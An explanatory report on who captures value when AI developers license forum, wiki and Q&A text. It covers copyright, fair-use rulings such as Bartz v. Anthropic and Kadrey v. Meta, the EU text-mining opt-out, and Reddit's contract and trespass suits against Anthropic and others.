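# Who captures value when AI developers must license online community text

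## Online community text and the route it takes into AI models

Community text is the posts, answers, comments and articles that users of a shared website write, mostly without pay. It makes up most of the content on forums such as Reddit, wikis such as Wikipedia, and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. AI developers, the companies and groups that train or operate AI models, have for years used this text both to build their models and to answer questions with them. At first they mostly copied it for free, but since 2023 several platforms that host it have asked for payment. Some developers have agreed to pay, and others are fighting the platforms in court. When developers do pay, the money usually goes from one company to another, and the contributors who wrote the text take no part in the sale.

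Reddit alone held 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments at the end of 2023, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported from the company's filings, and anyone can read most of them without an account. Developers want this text for its form as well as its volume. People ask questions, answer and correct one another, and other users upvote the better replies. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), filed in its lawsuit against the AI developer Anthropic, describes how Anthropic's researchers used those votes in 2021 to train a model to judge which of two replies people prefer. They took about 1.1 million pairs of comment threads and labelled as "better" the thread in each pair whose last comment had more upvotes. Users who had only voted and never written a comment therefore supplied part of the training data.

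### From the writer to the platform

Suppose someone on Reddit asks why a boiler keeps losing pressure, and a heating engineer replies with four paragraphs about expansion vessels. The engineer owns the copyright in the reply from the moment of writing it and, under the usual terms of such sites, keeps it after posting. But by posting, the engineer also grants the platform a licence, which is permission to use the text on stated terms. The platform may store, display and adapt the reply, and commonly may pass those permissions on to business partners. The licence is non-exclusive, so the engineer can still put the reply on a blog or sell it to a trade magazine.

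Reddit therefore does not own the boiler reply in the way a newspaper owns an article by its staff, and this matters in its lawsuits. In a case against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, Reddit claims to own the copyright only in what the company itself wrote. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary of a ruling in that case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, puts this at tens of thousands of posts and comments, on a site with billions. In Reddit's suit against it, Anthropic argued that Reddit had disguised a copyright complaint as a contract dispute because it does not own the copyrights in its users' posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge returned the case to a state court. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the judge found that Reddit's rights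 under its user agreement are distinct from copyright.

Reddit does own its servers and software, which it describes as its personal property. Its user agreement forbids anyone to scrape the site (copy its pages in bulk by automated means) without prior written consent. Someone who wants one reply about boilers needs only a working web page, but a developer who wants all 16 billion comments needs Reddit's servers to answer an enormous number of requests, and Reddit pays its delivery network according to the volume of data sent. Control of bulk access therefore gives a platform much of the protection that copyright gives a publisher.

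Stack Overflow publishes its users' contributions under different terms, using a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission that a writer can grant to everyone. This licence, Attribution-ShareAlike or CC BY-SA, lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, on two conditions that Stack Overflow (2009) set out in a blog post. The copier must credit the writer, and anyone who alters the text or builds on it may distribute the result only under the same kind of licence. A programmer who rewrites fifty answers into a handbook and sells it must therefore let others copy the handbook. Stack Overflow's help page *What is the license for the content I post?* applies these terms to every public post, though the version of the licence depends on the date. Wikipedia uses the same licence.

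Share-alike terms leave the platform with less to sell. Stack Overflow cannot charge developers for permission to copy the text, since the public already has it, but it can charge for fast, complete and up-to-date access. It may also be able to sell an exemption from the duty to credit the writers. Its terms of service also grant the company separate rights, and users have argued since 2023 about how far those rights extend.

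### Feeds, scrapers and public datasets

The boiler reply can reach a developer through a paid feed, through a scraper or as part of a public dataset.

A paid feed normally runs through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can use to get data from another. A program using Reddit's API can request, for example, every new comment in a forum on heating and receive tidy records, instead of loading web pages and separating the text from menus and advertisements. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit, it said the API would give it "real-time, structured, and unique content". Reddit also requires its licensees to connect to a second interface, which notifies them whenever a user deletes a post or comment so that they can delete their own copy. A developer that obtains a post or comment by some other route gets no such notice.

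A scraper is a program that fetches web pages much as a browser does and keeps the text. Site owners use robots.txt, a public file, to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should stay out of. A program can ignore the file and load those pages anyway, unless the site has some other barrier. Anthropic announced in July 2024 that Reddit had been on its block list since May. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than a hundred thousand times in the following months. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims and has promised to defend itself "vigorously" (Fortune, 2025).

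Scrapers can collect forum text without visiting the forum. Reddit's complaint against SerpApi and Perplexity, as Loeb & Loeb summarise it, concerns the snippets of Reddit posts in Google's search results. Google blocks automated visitors to those results. SerpApi sells a tool that allegedly gets past the block by imitating human behaviour, and Perplexity allegedly used it to collect the snippets. If so, Perplexity could obtain a few lines of the boiler reply from Google without a licence, even though Google had licensed the text from Reddit.

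Public datasets are collections that someone has already gathered and made available for free. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, is among the best known, and Stack Overflow released a free bulk copy of its users' posts in 2009. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), a survey of how developers buy data, treats such collections as a competitive baseline that holds down prices in the commercial market, because buyers will not pay much for text that closely resembles what they can download for free. A platform that later shuts its API cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

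### Training and retrieval

Once the reply has arrived, the developer can use it in two different ways. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this over a corpus, the whole collection of training text, which for a large model runs to trillions of words. The boiler reply shifts the numbers a little, as do many other texts about heating. The finished model works whether or not the developer keeps the text. Unless the model has memorised the reply, nobody can find it in the model and remove it. If the engineer deletes the reply a year later, a licensee can leave it out of the next training run, but the model already in use does not change.

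Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks the chatbot a question. The system searches the web or a database for relevant passages and adds the best ones to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes a reply that draws on those passages and may link to them. The system must have access to the passage itself when the question is asked, but the model does not need to have been trained on it.

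Training requires a large stock of text, much of which can be old. An explanation of expansion vessels from 2014 is about as instructive as one from last week, and an old argument is about as useful for showing how people argue. Retrieval requires a continuing supply of new text, because someone who asks why yesterday's software update broke their printer needs a post from yesterday or today, which no archive contains. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas draw a similar line between a dataset or corpus, which is a finished collection, and a stream, which is a continuous feed whose seller charges for access over time.

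The distinction between training and retrieval is not perfectly sharp. Developers keep training new models, and a model trained on nothing written since 2023 will lack information about later products and events. Retrieval systems also often return old answers. In its pleading, quoted by SDNY Blog, Reddit groups the two uses together, saying that AI companies need a consistent source of new data to "train and operate their AI products". Still, the difference matters a great deal for who can charge whom. A developer that copied Reddit's archive in 2022 can keep training on it, lawfully or not, and Reddit has no technical means of stopping it. But a platform can withhold the text its users have yet to write. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement that the feed will help its products with Reddit content "especially on recent topics".

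The route ends with the person with the leaking boiler, who now asks a chatbot and reads three sentences of advice. The answer probably doesn't name the engineer, and although it may link to the thread, the reader has little need to follow the link. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has complained about this last step even where the AI company is a paying licensee. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes him as saying of the summaries Google places above its search results that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit".

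### The end of free bulk access in 2023

Until early 2023, developers could collect community text in bulk through free APIs. Platforms had reason to allow this because outside programmers used the same APIs to build reading apps and moderation tools. Twitter introduced API fees of up to $42,000 a month in February, and on 18 April Reddit announced a paid tier for users who needed more data or broader rights. By then, both Google and OpenAI had acknowledged training on Reddit data. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the *New York Times* that "we don't need to give all of that value" to some of the world's largest companies for free (quoted in Gordon, 2023, *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*).

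Stack Overflow said within days that it would charge too. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, gave two reasons, described in the news commentary *Data Does Not Want to Be Free*. He argued that training on the site's text broke the duty to credit its writers, and that a platform that earned money from AI developers could reinvest it in its communities. Paying the platform does not by itself credit the writers, so the case for a fee rests mostly on the second reason.

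Reddit said that researchers and the makers of helpful tools would keep free access, and Stack Overflow's Chandrasekar wanted to charge only companies building large commercial models, according to the *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Will Charge AI Giants For Training Data* (2023). Reddit also had motives besides AI. The developer of an independent Reddit app, citing calls with staff, told users that free access for such apps would probably end too, and that the staff had mentioned server costs and what Reddit loses when people don't use its official app. *Data Does Not Want to Be Free* raised the concern that fees would shut out small AI groups and leave the field to a few rich companies.

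The platforms had rewritten their own rules and begun to restrict access, which was enough to get some buyers to negotiate even though these announcements did not change copyright law. Reddit (2026) reported $140.0 million of revenue from sources other than advertising in 2025, up from $15.2 million in 2023. That revenue includes more than licensing, and it is still small compared with the company's $2.1 billion from advertising.

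### Value capture

Value capture is the share of the total gain from using the text that one party keeps. Suppose a body of community text would make a developer 100 better off, before any payment for it. If the platform sells access for 20 and passes none of that on to contributors, the developer captures 80, the platform 20 and the contributors 0. If the developer could copy the text freely, it would capture the whole 100. In this example, the licence creates no new value and transfers 20 from the developer to the platform.

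Unlike most goods, text can be used by one buyer without leaving less for the next. If three developers each gain 100 from the same archive and each pay 20, the platform collects 60 out of 300. That is three times what it would earn from one developer, but still a fifth of the total gain. A platform's licensing income, however large, is therefore weak evidence about value capture without an estimate of what the buyers gained.

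The claim that contributors received nothing is open to dispute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class arrangements like Reddit's as implicit exchanges, in which users receive a free service and give up rights in their text through the terms of service. On that view, the engineer has already been compensated with free hosting and other people's answers. But the engineer accepted those terms before anyone was selling forum replies to AI developers, and would have had the same free hosting without the sale. Counting only money from the deals themselves, contributors usually receive nothing. Of the 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, across news, books, music and other material as well as forums, 7 paid the people who had made the work, and Reddit's users were not among those paid.

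## When copyright law requires a licence

A developer has to copy the boiler reply to train a model on it, and under US copyright law the right to copy it belongs to the engineer. Whether the developer needs the engineer's permission depends mainly on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. A developer that fails to do so does not necessarily have to withdraw its model. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), one of the first US rulings on training, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that the defendant will often have to buy a licence.

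### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. The main question about purpose is whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different aim and does not simply replace the original. A commercial motive counts against the defendant, but less so when the use is highly transformative. Under the second factor, novels get stronger protection than factual writing. Judges weigh the factors together rather than tallying them, and the Supreme Court has called market harm "the single most important element".

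In some ways the boiler reply is an easier case for a developer than a novel would be. It consists mostly of facts about heating systems, and copyright protects the engineer's wording but not the facts. Nobody sells the reply, so the engineer has no lost sales to point to. The developer does copy all of it, but courts have excused copying whole works when the purpose required it, as when Google scanned entire books to build a search tool. The developer would find it harder to show that its use has a different purpose. People read a novel for pleasure and use a chatbot for other things, but the reply explains why a boiler loses pressure, and a chatbot does the same when asked.

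### Two rulings on training with books

In June 2025, the federal court for the Northern District of California issued two rulings within three days on training AI with books. In the first, Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, which contractors cut up, scanned and threw away. Anthropic kept all the files in a permanent central library, from which engineers chose books for training. They made a working copy of each chosen book, then a cleaned copy, then a copy in number codes that stand for fragments of words, which the training process copied repeatedly.

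Alsup ruled on each use separately. He found the training fair and "exceedingly transformative", comparing the model to a reader who absorbs great books and then writes something different. He wrote that making people pay each time they draw on a book they have read would be "unthinkable". He assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, but this did not change the result, because Anthropic's software kept infringing text from reaching users and the authors did not claim otherwise. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, since each digital copy replaced a printed one.

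Judge Alsup ruled that keeping pirated copies in a general-purpose library was not fair use, which left Anthropic exposed to damages. He also doubted that a developer could excuse piracy by training on the files and immediately deleting them. He called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025), but did not decide the case on that ground.

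The second case, Kadrey v. Meta, involved thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. It had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the rights to license books for training. Some publishers did not answer, and only one proposed a price. Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirate library already held most of the books it had been negotiating for.

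Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he treated the downloads as a step towards training, whereas Alsup had treated the pirated library as a separate use. The lawyers Chauvet and Lam (2025) explain in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* that the thirteen authors suing Meta then needed to win decisively on market harm. They did not, so Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he warned that training without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. His ruling binds only those thirteen authors. In July 2026, Contreras (2026) listed no appeal of the fair use ruling and a pending trial on other issues. One open claim is that Meta passed pirated files to others while downloading them.

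Llama's early training data also included Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Chhabria mentions them in his order only as background, because the plaintiffs had not sued over that text.

### A competitor trained on Westlaw

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from those decisions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

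On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used Thomson Reuters' headnotes for a purpose very similar to the company's own and meant to compete directly with it. ROSS advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

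ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing decisions. The opinion states that it "was not a generative AI", so whether training a chatbot is fair use remains open. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect other litigants to test the opinion's reasoning in pending cases almost immediately. If judges extend that reasoning to chatbots, one that answers programming questions is more exposed to liability than one that drafts emails, because it competes with the site whose answers helped to train it.

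The ruling also bears on whether short texts qualify for copyright. Westlaw's editors try to keep headnotes under 800 characters and generally follow the opinion's wording, but the judges found the headnotes original enough to protect. Four paragraphs on expansion vessels would probably qualify too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a statement if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If the judges had accepted that objection, short technical answers would have been among the texts most at risk of losing protection.

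### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major ruling is likely to come from New York. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen such cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

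The authors asked Stein on 4 September 2026 to decide the case without a trial, according to the Authors Guild (2026), and the other parties filed similar motions that month. Outside groups submitted 56 briefs, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither, by Kang's (2026) count in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, took neither side. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), published on 24 November, reported that the parties had finished their written arguments and that the court would schedule a hearing. Stein has not yet certified the authors' case as a class action, so it is unclear how many writers a ruling would cover.

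### Are lost licence fees a market harm?

The plaintiffs in both California cases argued that unpaid training harmed them because they could have charged for it. Both judges rejected this argument, which Chhabria called "circular", according to the law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. Suppose a publisher would have charged Meta $20 million to train on its books. The publisher has lost that money only if Meta owed it, which depends on whether training is fair use. A judge who counts the $20 million as harm has therefore assumed that training is not fair use, when the harm is supposed to help decide whether it is. Any owner can also say that it would have charged the defendant something, so counting such fees would favour the owner in every case.

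Copyright owners reply that the market for training licences is real. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an organisation of creators, argues in a brief that "robust licensing markets" exist and that courts can count harm to them. It cites American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, a 1994 decision of the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles, and the court counted the lost fees because a clearing house was already selling permission to photocopy. The judges tried to limit the circularity by counting only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Under that test, each new licensing deal helps the plaintiffs. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of content licences between rightsholders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026.

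The law professor Matthew Sag disputes that such deals prove much. In his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports neither party, he argues that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Second Circuit precedent also supports him. In 2006 that court let a publisher print small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead without paying, and refused to count the lost licence fees because the use was transformative. The dispute in New York may therefore depend on which precedent Stein finds closer to training.

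Sag also argues that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not establish a broader market for training rights. This applies especially well to community text, because a developer might pay Reddit or Stack Overflow for convenient access even if it knew that training was fair use. These platforms' deals are therefore weaker evidence of a market for copyright permission than a book publisher's would be.

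Texaco's limit excludes purely hypothetical fees but does not remove the circularity. Whether developers sign licences depends partly on how they expect judges to rule, so the market a court observes is partly a result of legal uncertainty. A developer that pays one publisher to avoid a lawsuit may give the next publisher evidence of a licensing market to use in its own lawsuit.

### Dilution by machine-written work

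Chhabria thought the authors in Kadrey had missed a better argument, "market dilution". A model trained on biographies can write endless biographies cheaply. Readers would still buy Robert Caro's famous book on Lyndon B. Johnson, he wrote, but lesser-known books about Johnson would lose sales, and fewer people would bother to write them. He applied the same reasoning to magazine articles and to typical romance and spy novels. The argument is not circular, because the lost money comes from book sales, not from a fee for training. The authors offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*, Chhabria expected plaintiffs with better evidence to win often.

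Alsup had already dismissed the idea, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also produce an explosion of competing books, and that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because one person with a model can produce countless works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

The same disagreement appears in the New York briefs, and by a count Kang cites, at least 44 of them discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warns of lost revenue from a flood of AI-generated books. Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad fair use and for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, points out that the romance novelist Julia Quinn cannot use copyright to keep rival romances off the market if they don't copy hers. Chhabria's critics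 have a good point about the output, since a new biography of Johnson doesn't infringe anyone's copyright by selling well. Chhabria would answer that the developer copied existing biographies to make such competition possible, and that fair use is the test for judging that copying.

The dilution argument would help forum contributors much less than novelists. The engineer was never going to sell the boiler reply, so machine-written replies do not reduce the engineer's income. They may reduce visits to the forum, but the platform would lose the advertising revenue, and it does not own the copyright in the reply. The statute also mentions the "value" of a work, so contributors could still argue that AI answers reduce that value by leaving them fewer readers and less recognition, but they would have to prove the loss without sales figures.

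### Why a publishers' win need not pay forum users

Even if Judge Stein rules that OpenAI needed licences for the books and news articles it trained on, forum users with the same kind of claim would face practical obstacles that publishers do not. Only the owner of a copyright, or the holder of an exclusive right under it, can sue for infringement. Reddit's licence from its users is non-exclusive, so Reddit generally cannot sue over their posts. The users can, but there are millions of them, many write under pseudonyms, and each owns only a small part of the text.

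Registration is a further obstacle, because an American writer must register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing over it. Writers can generally claim statutory damages only if they register before the infringement begins or within three months of publication. These damages range from $750 to $150,000 per work and do not require proof of a loss. Other writers can claim only their actual losses and the infringer's profits from the work. A writer can register up to fifty short online texts together, but few people would do so for posts giving advice about boilers.

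The losses would be tiny. Even if all of Reddit's non-advertising revenue in 2025 had come from licensing, it would amount to less than one cent per post or comment on the site. No lawyer would take the engineer's case for that sum. A class action could combine millions of small claims, but the largest one so far shows that eligibility rules can exclude most writers.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, the largest known copyright payout in US history according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'* (2026). The court gave final approval in July 2026, as Williams (2026) notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. A work had to pass several tests to qualify:

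- It was in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded, Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror.
- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers that publishers and Amazon assign to books.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- That registration also came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

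About 480,000 works passed, and the settlement comes to roughly $3,000 for each before legal fees, or four times the statutory minimum. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies. Many were duplicates, but many other books failed because nobody had registered them in time. The boiler reply fails every test. Alsup's reasoning about piracy also does not obviously extend to it, since a developer that scrapes a public forum takes the text from the site where its writer chose to post it.

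If publishers win a ruling that training requires permission, Reddit could profit too. Developers would also need permission for forum posts, and negotiating with millions of pseudonymous writers would be impractical. Reddit can pass on its users' permission, so a developer could license the whole archive in one deal. The ruling would therefore give developers another reason to pay Reddit, even though its users own the copyright. Reddit also has contract claims that do not depend on fair use.

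The effect would be different for Stack Overflow and Wikipedia because of their Creative Commons licences. The licences' credit and share-alike conditions apply only to uses that need permission, so developers can ignore them if training is fair use. Otherwise, a developer would have to meet the conditions or obtain other permission, and judges would have to decide what crediting millions of writers means for a model. Contributors might then get recognition, but the licence would still not entitle them to payment.

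Economists and legal scholars have long justified fair use partly as a remedy for market failure, where the owner is unlikely to license a valuable use. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 1982 and lists the usual obstacles to bargaining, including unclear ownership and the difficulty of dealing with millions of creators. On that theory, the case for fair use is stronger for forum posts than for books, at least while developers must bargain with each writer. A platform that can license everyone's posts at once removes most of the difficulty and so weakens the case for unlicensed copying, whether or not it shares the proceeds.

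### The opt-out in the European Union

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. For online text, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, from which rightsholders cannot opt out. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs.

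If a US court finds training to be fair use, the owner's objection does not matter. In the EU, a valid opt-out removes the exception for text mining, so the developer needs a licence. If a site posts no notice, its text is free to mine. The right to opt out belongs to the rightsholder, who on a forum is usually the user. But a user cannot edit Reddit's robots.txt file or attach a machine-readable notice to a single comment, so in practice the platform decides. Jurcys and Fenwick quote critics who think opt-outs are unlikely to meaningfully improve the position of individual rightsholders.

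European courts are still working out what the exception covers. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to short prompts. The judges held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model, and that the text-mining exception covers copies made for analysis but not lasting copies like these. Alsup had assumed similar memorisation in Bartz and still found the training to be fair use. The German ruling gives more protection to song lyrics, which appear on many websites, than to the boiler reply, because models are much less likely to memorise a text that appears only once or twice in their training data.

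In 2025, a Hungarian court referred Like Company v. Google, a press publisher's dispute over Google's chatbot, to the EU Court of Justice. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction and, if so, whether the text-mining exception permits it. The Court of Justice's interpretations of EU law bind national courts in every member state, whereas the Munich decision is a regional court's ruling in a dispute between two parties.

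## How platforms use contracts and access barriers to demand payment

A platform that does not own its users' posts can still object to how a developer obtained them. In its motion against Anthropic, Reddit compares its site to a bookshop and says that whether Anthropic may train on books it has lawfully acquired is a separate question from whether it may steal them from the shop. Fair use is relevant only to the first question, because it is a defence to copyright infringement and not to breach of contract or trespass. If judges accept this distinction, a platform can demand payment for access even where training on the text is lawful.

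Platforms have had less success with the federal law against computer hacking. In 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California, indicated that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not break that law. Reddit's lawsuits rely on other grounds. Its suit against Anthropic uses California contract and tort law, and its suit against SerpApi and Perplexity mainly uses a federal law against bypassing technical protections.

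### Reddit's five claims against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025. The complaint makes five claims, none for copyright infringement (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reddit v. Anthropic Complaint (PDF)*, 2025).

To win on breach of contract, Reddit must prove that it had a contract with Anthropic, that it met its own obligations, that Anthropic breached the contract and that the breach caused a loss. The existence of a contract is open to dispute because a bot never clicks "I agree". Courts generally enforce a website's terms only against visitors who had notice of them and signalled acceptance by their actions. A company that keeps returning to a site after learning of its terms is easier to bind than a casual reader. The claim also depends on the exact wording of the terms. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in a scraping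 suit because the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit logged-out visitors from scraping public pages.

Reddit's agreement lets bots crawl the site within the limits of its robots.txt file but forbids scraping without consent. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer accepted that reading at a March 2026 hearing but called the contract "an allegation of a bargain" rather than a fact.

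Reddit pleads unjust enrichment as an alternative in case its contract claim fails, because courts usually allow unjust enrichment claims only where no valid contract covers the matter. Reddit must show that Anthropic received a benefit at Reddit's expense and that keeping it without payment would be unfair.

Trespass to chattels protects movable property, in this case Reddit's servers. Reddit must prove that Anthropic intentionally interfered with them and caused harm. The California Supreme Court set a demanding standard in 2003. It ruled for a former Intel employee who had sent mass emails to the company's staff, because the emails had neither damaged nor slowed Intel's computers. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site, which has over 100 million users a day, more than 100,000 times. If each visit loaded one megabyte, delivering the pages would have cost Reddit roughly ten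 dollars at ordinary retail prices.

The claim for interference with contract concerns Reddit's agreement with its users. Reddit must prove that Anthropic knew of that agreement, intentionally disrupted it and caused a loss. Reddit says it promises users privacy protections, including the ability to delete what they have written. Scrapers undermine that promise because, unlike licensees, they get no notice of deletions.

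California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff who has lost money or property needs to prove only one of these. Reddit alleges all three, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. It claims that Anthropic's trespass and interference were unlawful, that taking Reddit's content gave Anthropic an unfair advantage, and that Anthropic misled the public by claiming to honour robots.txt. A judge can order a company to stop such practices and return money it took, but the statute does not provide for damages.

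### Anthropic's preemption argument

Anthropic's main defence so far is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces equivalent claims under state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state claim when the work is of a kind that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute the work. A state claim survives if it requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. For example, if someone breaks into a poet's house and photocopies an unpublished poem, copyright law preempts a state claim for the copying but not one for the break-in.

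The rule keeps copyright uniform across the country and preserves its limits. Without it, a state could let people sue under a different legal claim over copying that Congress left free, including fair use.

Anthropic moved Reddit's scraping lawsuit to federal court in July 2025. It argued that the claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and interference, and parts of the unfair competition claim, were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). On this view, Reddit is really objecting to Anthropic copying posts and using them to build a product.

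Reddit's complaint gives this argument some support. In it, Reddit says it is harmed by unauthorised commercial use because it "has established a market for licensing content", according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. A lost licence fee is the kind of loss that copyright owners claim. If Anthropic's bots had loaded the same pages and discarded the text, Reddit would have had much less reason to sue.

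Reddit replies that preemption depends on what a plaintiff has to prove, not why it sued. Reddit must show that the defendant broke a promise about access or disrupted someone else's privacy agreement, which a copyright owner does not have to show. Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, told Bloomberg Government that the suit was an "inartful dodge". The intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram told the same outlet that Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove, and that state law gives it "more levers".

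### What the 2026 order decided

Reddit asked the federal court to send its case against Anthropic back to state court, relying on the distinction between ordinary and complete preemption. Ordinary preemption is a defence that a state judge can consider like any other. Complete preemption, which is rarer, makes a state claim federal from the start, so the defendant can move the case to federal court. Anthropic needed complete preemption to keep the case there.

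On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson returned the case to San Francisco. She agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's content is the kind of material copyright covers, but found that every claim included an element beyond copyright. The user agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's infrastructure, which copyright does not do. For unjust enrichment, she pointed to allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). The interference claim concerned users' privacy, which is separate from rights of reproduction or distribution.

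The order settled which court would hear the case, not whether Anthropic had scraped Reddit unlawfully or owed Reddit anything. Thompson did write that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic and that Reddit had "met its burden of proof" on interference, but Rijo notes that she was relying on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. The rules also favoured Reddit, because a federal judge must send a case back if there is any doubt about whether it belongs in federal court.

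Anthropic then raised preemption again in state court through a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails even if everything in it is true. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, writes that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. No news outlet appears to have reported a decision by early December.

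### X Corp. v. Bright Data

However, in 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a very similar complaint, a year before he decided Bartz. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, had sued the Israeli company Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. Like Reddit, X relied on its terms of service and on claims such as trespass and interference with contract.

Alsup separated X's complaints about access from its complaints about copying. The access claims failed because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping impaired its servers or caused other harm. He held that federal law preempted the claims about copying and selling posts, relying on conflict preemption rather than section 301. Conflict preemption bars a state claim that would obstruct the purposes of a federal law, even if the claim has an extra element.

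X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, just as Reddit's users do. Alsup objected that X still wanted the power to stop other people from copying those posts and to charge those it allowed to copy them. X's terms would also have prohibited copying that fair use permits. In his view, X was trying to create a private copyright system to compete with the one Congress enacted.

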